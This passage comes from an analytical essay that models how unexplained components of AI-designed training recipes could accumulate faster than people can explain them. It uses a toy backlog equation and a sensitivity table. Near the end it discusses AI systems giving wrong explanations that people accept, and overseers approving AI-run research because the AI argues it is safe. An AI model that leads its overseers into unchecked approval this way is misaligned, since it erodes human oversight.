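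People may also not need to explain everything. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* recommends starting with findings whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse and findings that many others depend on. In a stack, this would often mean starting near the bottom. This is a sensible use of limited effort if people know which components the others depend on, but finding that out can take many training runs.

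Programmers sometimes hand a backlog back to AI. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of teams that build software agents, one developer describes giving the AI any bug that people can't understand, asking it for a fix and running the existing tests. The study concludes that this "bypassed rather than repaid" the debt. The software kept working, but the team depended more on AI to maintain it.

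The premise that old components become too hard to remove has the most evidence against it. In the protein simulations by Schmelkin and colleagues, nearly all old parts remained easy to reverse. AI laboratories also train new models often, and each one is a chance to leave out an old component.

But a new model usually inherits most of the old recipe, and removing a component takes experiments that someone has to pay for. Biologists also found the clearest entrenchment under strong selection for performance, which AI designers apply. Sometimes nobody removes a component even when it has a replacement. A developer in the study of agent builders complains that the AI had left an old implementation in the code beside the new one, so readers had to understand both. Some components, though probably a minority, will therefore stay for a long time.

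### An illustrative backlog model

A simple model shows how the premises work together. Its numbers are invented, and it is an illustration rather than a forecast. In each generation, AI designers add 10 unexplained components, and people have 12 units of effort to spend on explaining components. With no backlog, an explanation costs 1 unit. Each unexplained component left over from earlier generations adds 0.05 units to the cost of every explanation. If $U$ is the backlog at the start of a generation, the backlog at the end is

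$$U_{\text{next}} = U + 10 - \frac{12}{1+0.05U}$$

or zero if the result is negative.

The backlog stays the same when people explain exactly 10 components, which happens when each explanation takes 1.2 units, so the tipping point is $U = 4$. If the backlog starts at 3, people explain about 10.4 components, and the backlog falls to 2.6 and then disappears within three more generations. If it starts at 10, each explanation takes 1.5 units, so people explain only 8 components and the backlog rises to 12, then to 14.5 after another generation.

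If each explanation always takes 1 unit of effort, people explain 12 components per generation, however large the backlog is. A backlog of 10 then shrinks by 2 each generation and is gone after five. The table gives the results of changing other assumptions one at a time, starting from a backlog of 10.

| Version of the model | Tipping point | Backlog after five generations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 25.3 |
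| Cost doesn't depend on the backlog | None | 0 |
| Cost depends only on the backlog in a component's own group (five equal groups) | 20 | 4.4 |
| Designers add 12 components instead of 10 | 0 | 38.8 |
| A fifth of the old backlog drops out of the system each generation | 10 | 10 |

The tipping point arises because explanation gets harder. That increase in difficulty is an assumption of the model, so the model can't be evidence that tuning makes explanation harder. The size of the increase also depends on how widely components interact. If components fall into five separate groups, as Herbert Simon's idea of near-decomposability suggests they might, a backlog of 10 is comfortably safe.

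The spare effort matters almost as much. In the original version, people can explain 20% more components than designers add, as long as there is no backlog. If designers add 12 components, people have no effort to spare, and even the smallest backlog grows.

In the version where old components drop out, a backlog above the tipping point of 10 grows only until it reaches 20, where newly unexplained components exactly replace the ones that leave. So without entrenchment, a laboratory can still get stuck with a large backlog, but the backlog doesn't grow forever.

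The laboratory can also recover after crossing the tipping point. If it adds nothing for one generation, people can explain 8 of the 10 old components. That leaves a backlog of 2, which is below the tipping point, so the laboratory can go back to adding 10 per generation. But if it waits five generations before pausing, the backlog reaches 25.3 and the pause has to last four generations. During that wait, the effort needed to stop the backlog growing also rises from 15 units per generation to almost 23.

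Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, has a more elaborate model with a similar threshold. It concerns people who let AI do their reasoning and so accumulate work they couldn't check or reproduce themselves. Existing debt $b$ grows at a rate $r$, new debt $d$ arrives, and the person repays at most $p$. The debt grows despite maximum repayment whenever

$$d + rb > p$$

With $d = 10$, $p = 12$ and $r = 0.05$, which roughly match the numbers in the backlog model, the threshold is a debt of 40 rather than 4. Debt above Meng's threshold also grows at an accelerating rate, whereas the backlog of components can never grow by more than 10 per generation. Both models have thresholds because both assume old debt makes things worse. Meng justifies this assumption by arguing that gaps in basic knowledge make later learning and error-detection harder, but doesn't measure the rate. It is therefore unknown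 whether a real tipping point exists, or where it would be.

### What cheaper explanations would change

If AI systems halved the effort every explanation takes, people could explain as much with their 12 units as they now could with 24. The tipping point would rise from 4 to 28, and a backlog of 10 would clear in two generations. This possibility is the best reason to doubt that the backlog will grow without limit.

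But AI systems that explain components better will probably also design them faster. If the number of new components doubles as well, the tipping point goes back to 4, and a backlog of 10 grows to about 50 in five generations. Celik and Al-Hashimi make a similar point about research, where more capable models help with checking but also produce more material to check. The result depends on how fast explanation improves compared with design. Design may have the advantage, because a designer can see immediately from a score whether a change worked, while testing an explanation takes further experiments.

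AI systems might instead reduce the extra work caused by the backlog. A person investigating one component may struggle to keep thirty other unexplained ones in mind, but an AI system can read the whole recipe and every stored experiment. If that cut the extra work per component from 0.05 units to 0.01, the tipping point would be 20. But reading can't replace the training runs needed to separate the effects of several components.

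Wrong explanations could undo these gains without anyone noticing. Suppose the laboratory starts with no backlog, but one explanation in five is false and everyone believes it. In the first generation, people appear to explain all 10 components but really explain 8. The other 2 are recorded as explained, but they make later work harder, just as other unexplained components do. The true backlog reaches 2, then 4, then 6, while the official backlog stays at zero. People first fail to get through all the new components in the fourth generation, and by then the true backlog is past the tipping point.

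People may accept such explanations because they can no longer dispute them. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) worries that people who approve each step of AI-run research may stop understanding it and let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to judges deciding on bail, who may hesitate to overrule a simple program that labels someone high-risk. A laboratory can reduce this danger by testing explanations on experiments that people choose, but those tests take some of the effort that AI was supposed to save.

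### How much of a difference in kind

The weakest version of the argument assumes only that designers keep unexplained components and add new ones faster than anyone can explain them. This implies that the number of components nobody understands will grow, but it would grow just as much if the components didn't build on one another, so stacking makes no difference in this version.

If tuning also makes components harder to explain, the effort of explaining them grows faster than their number. This is the mildest of the three senses of "different in kind". In the backlog model, explaining 20 old components at the current effort per component takes 40 units, while explaining 40 takes 120. The evidence supports a difference in this sense for some stacks, such as those with many finely tuned numbers, but not for others.

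If designers also outpace people, even in a temporary burst, the stronger sense applies, and there is a threshold past which the same effort achieves less and less. How long the problem lasts then depends on entrenchment, which stops the laboratory from discarding components to shrink the backlog. This version of the argument is coherent and worth planning for, but it depends on rates that nobody has measured.

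None of the five premises leads to the strongest sense, in which people could never obtain the explanation. All of them concern effort, and the unexplained components in the backlog model are ones that people could explain but haven't had time to. Dykstra also calls the arrival of AI agents a change in kind, meaning that software now takes part in analysing and justifying software. That can be true even if people could obtain every explanation.

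Conitzer describes a possible case of the strongest sense, in which an AI system comes to think about the world in concepts that people can't grasp. Asking people about its plans would then be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Some people reply that human intelligence is universal, so we can eventually understand anything, if slowly. Conitzer isn't sure. He imagines aliens who can predict the outcome of every experiment in ordinary mechanics but have so little intuition for it that they could never conceive of the wheel. People might likewise learn to predict the results of every ablation and still miss the idea behind a design.

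It is hard to rule out that AI designers will use concepts no human can grasp, but this has little to do with stacking. A component that rests on such a concept is just as incomprehensible on its own as in a stack of fifty. If people can grasp every concept involved, a long stack only gives them more to work through. The strongest claim for a difference in kind is therefore about the minds of AI designers, and even if it is true, it wouldn't show that a stack differs from the same number of separate components.
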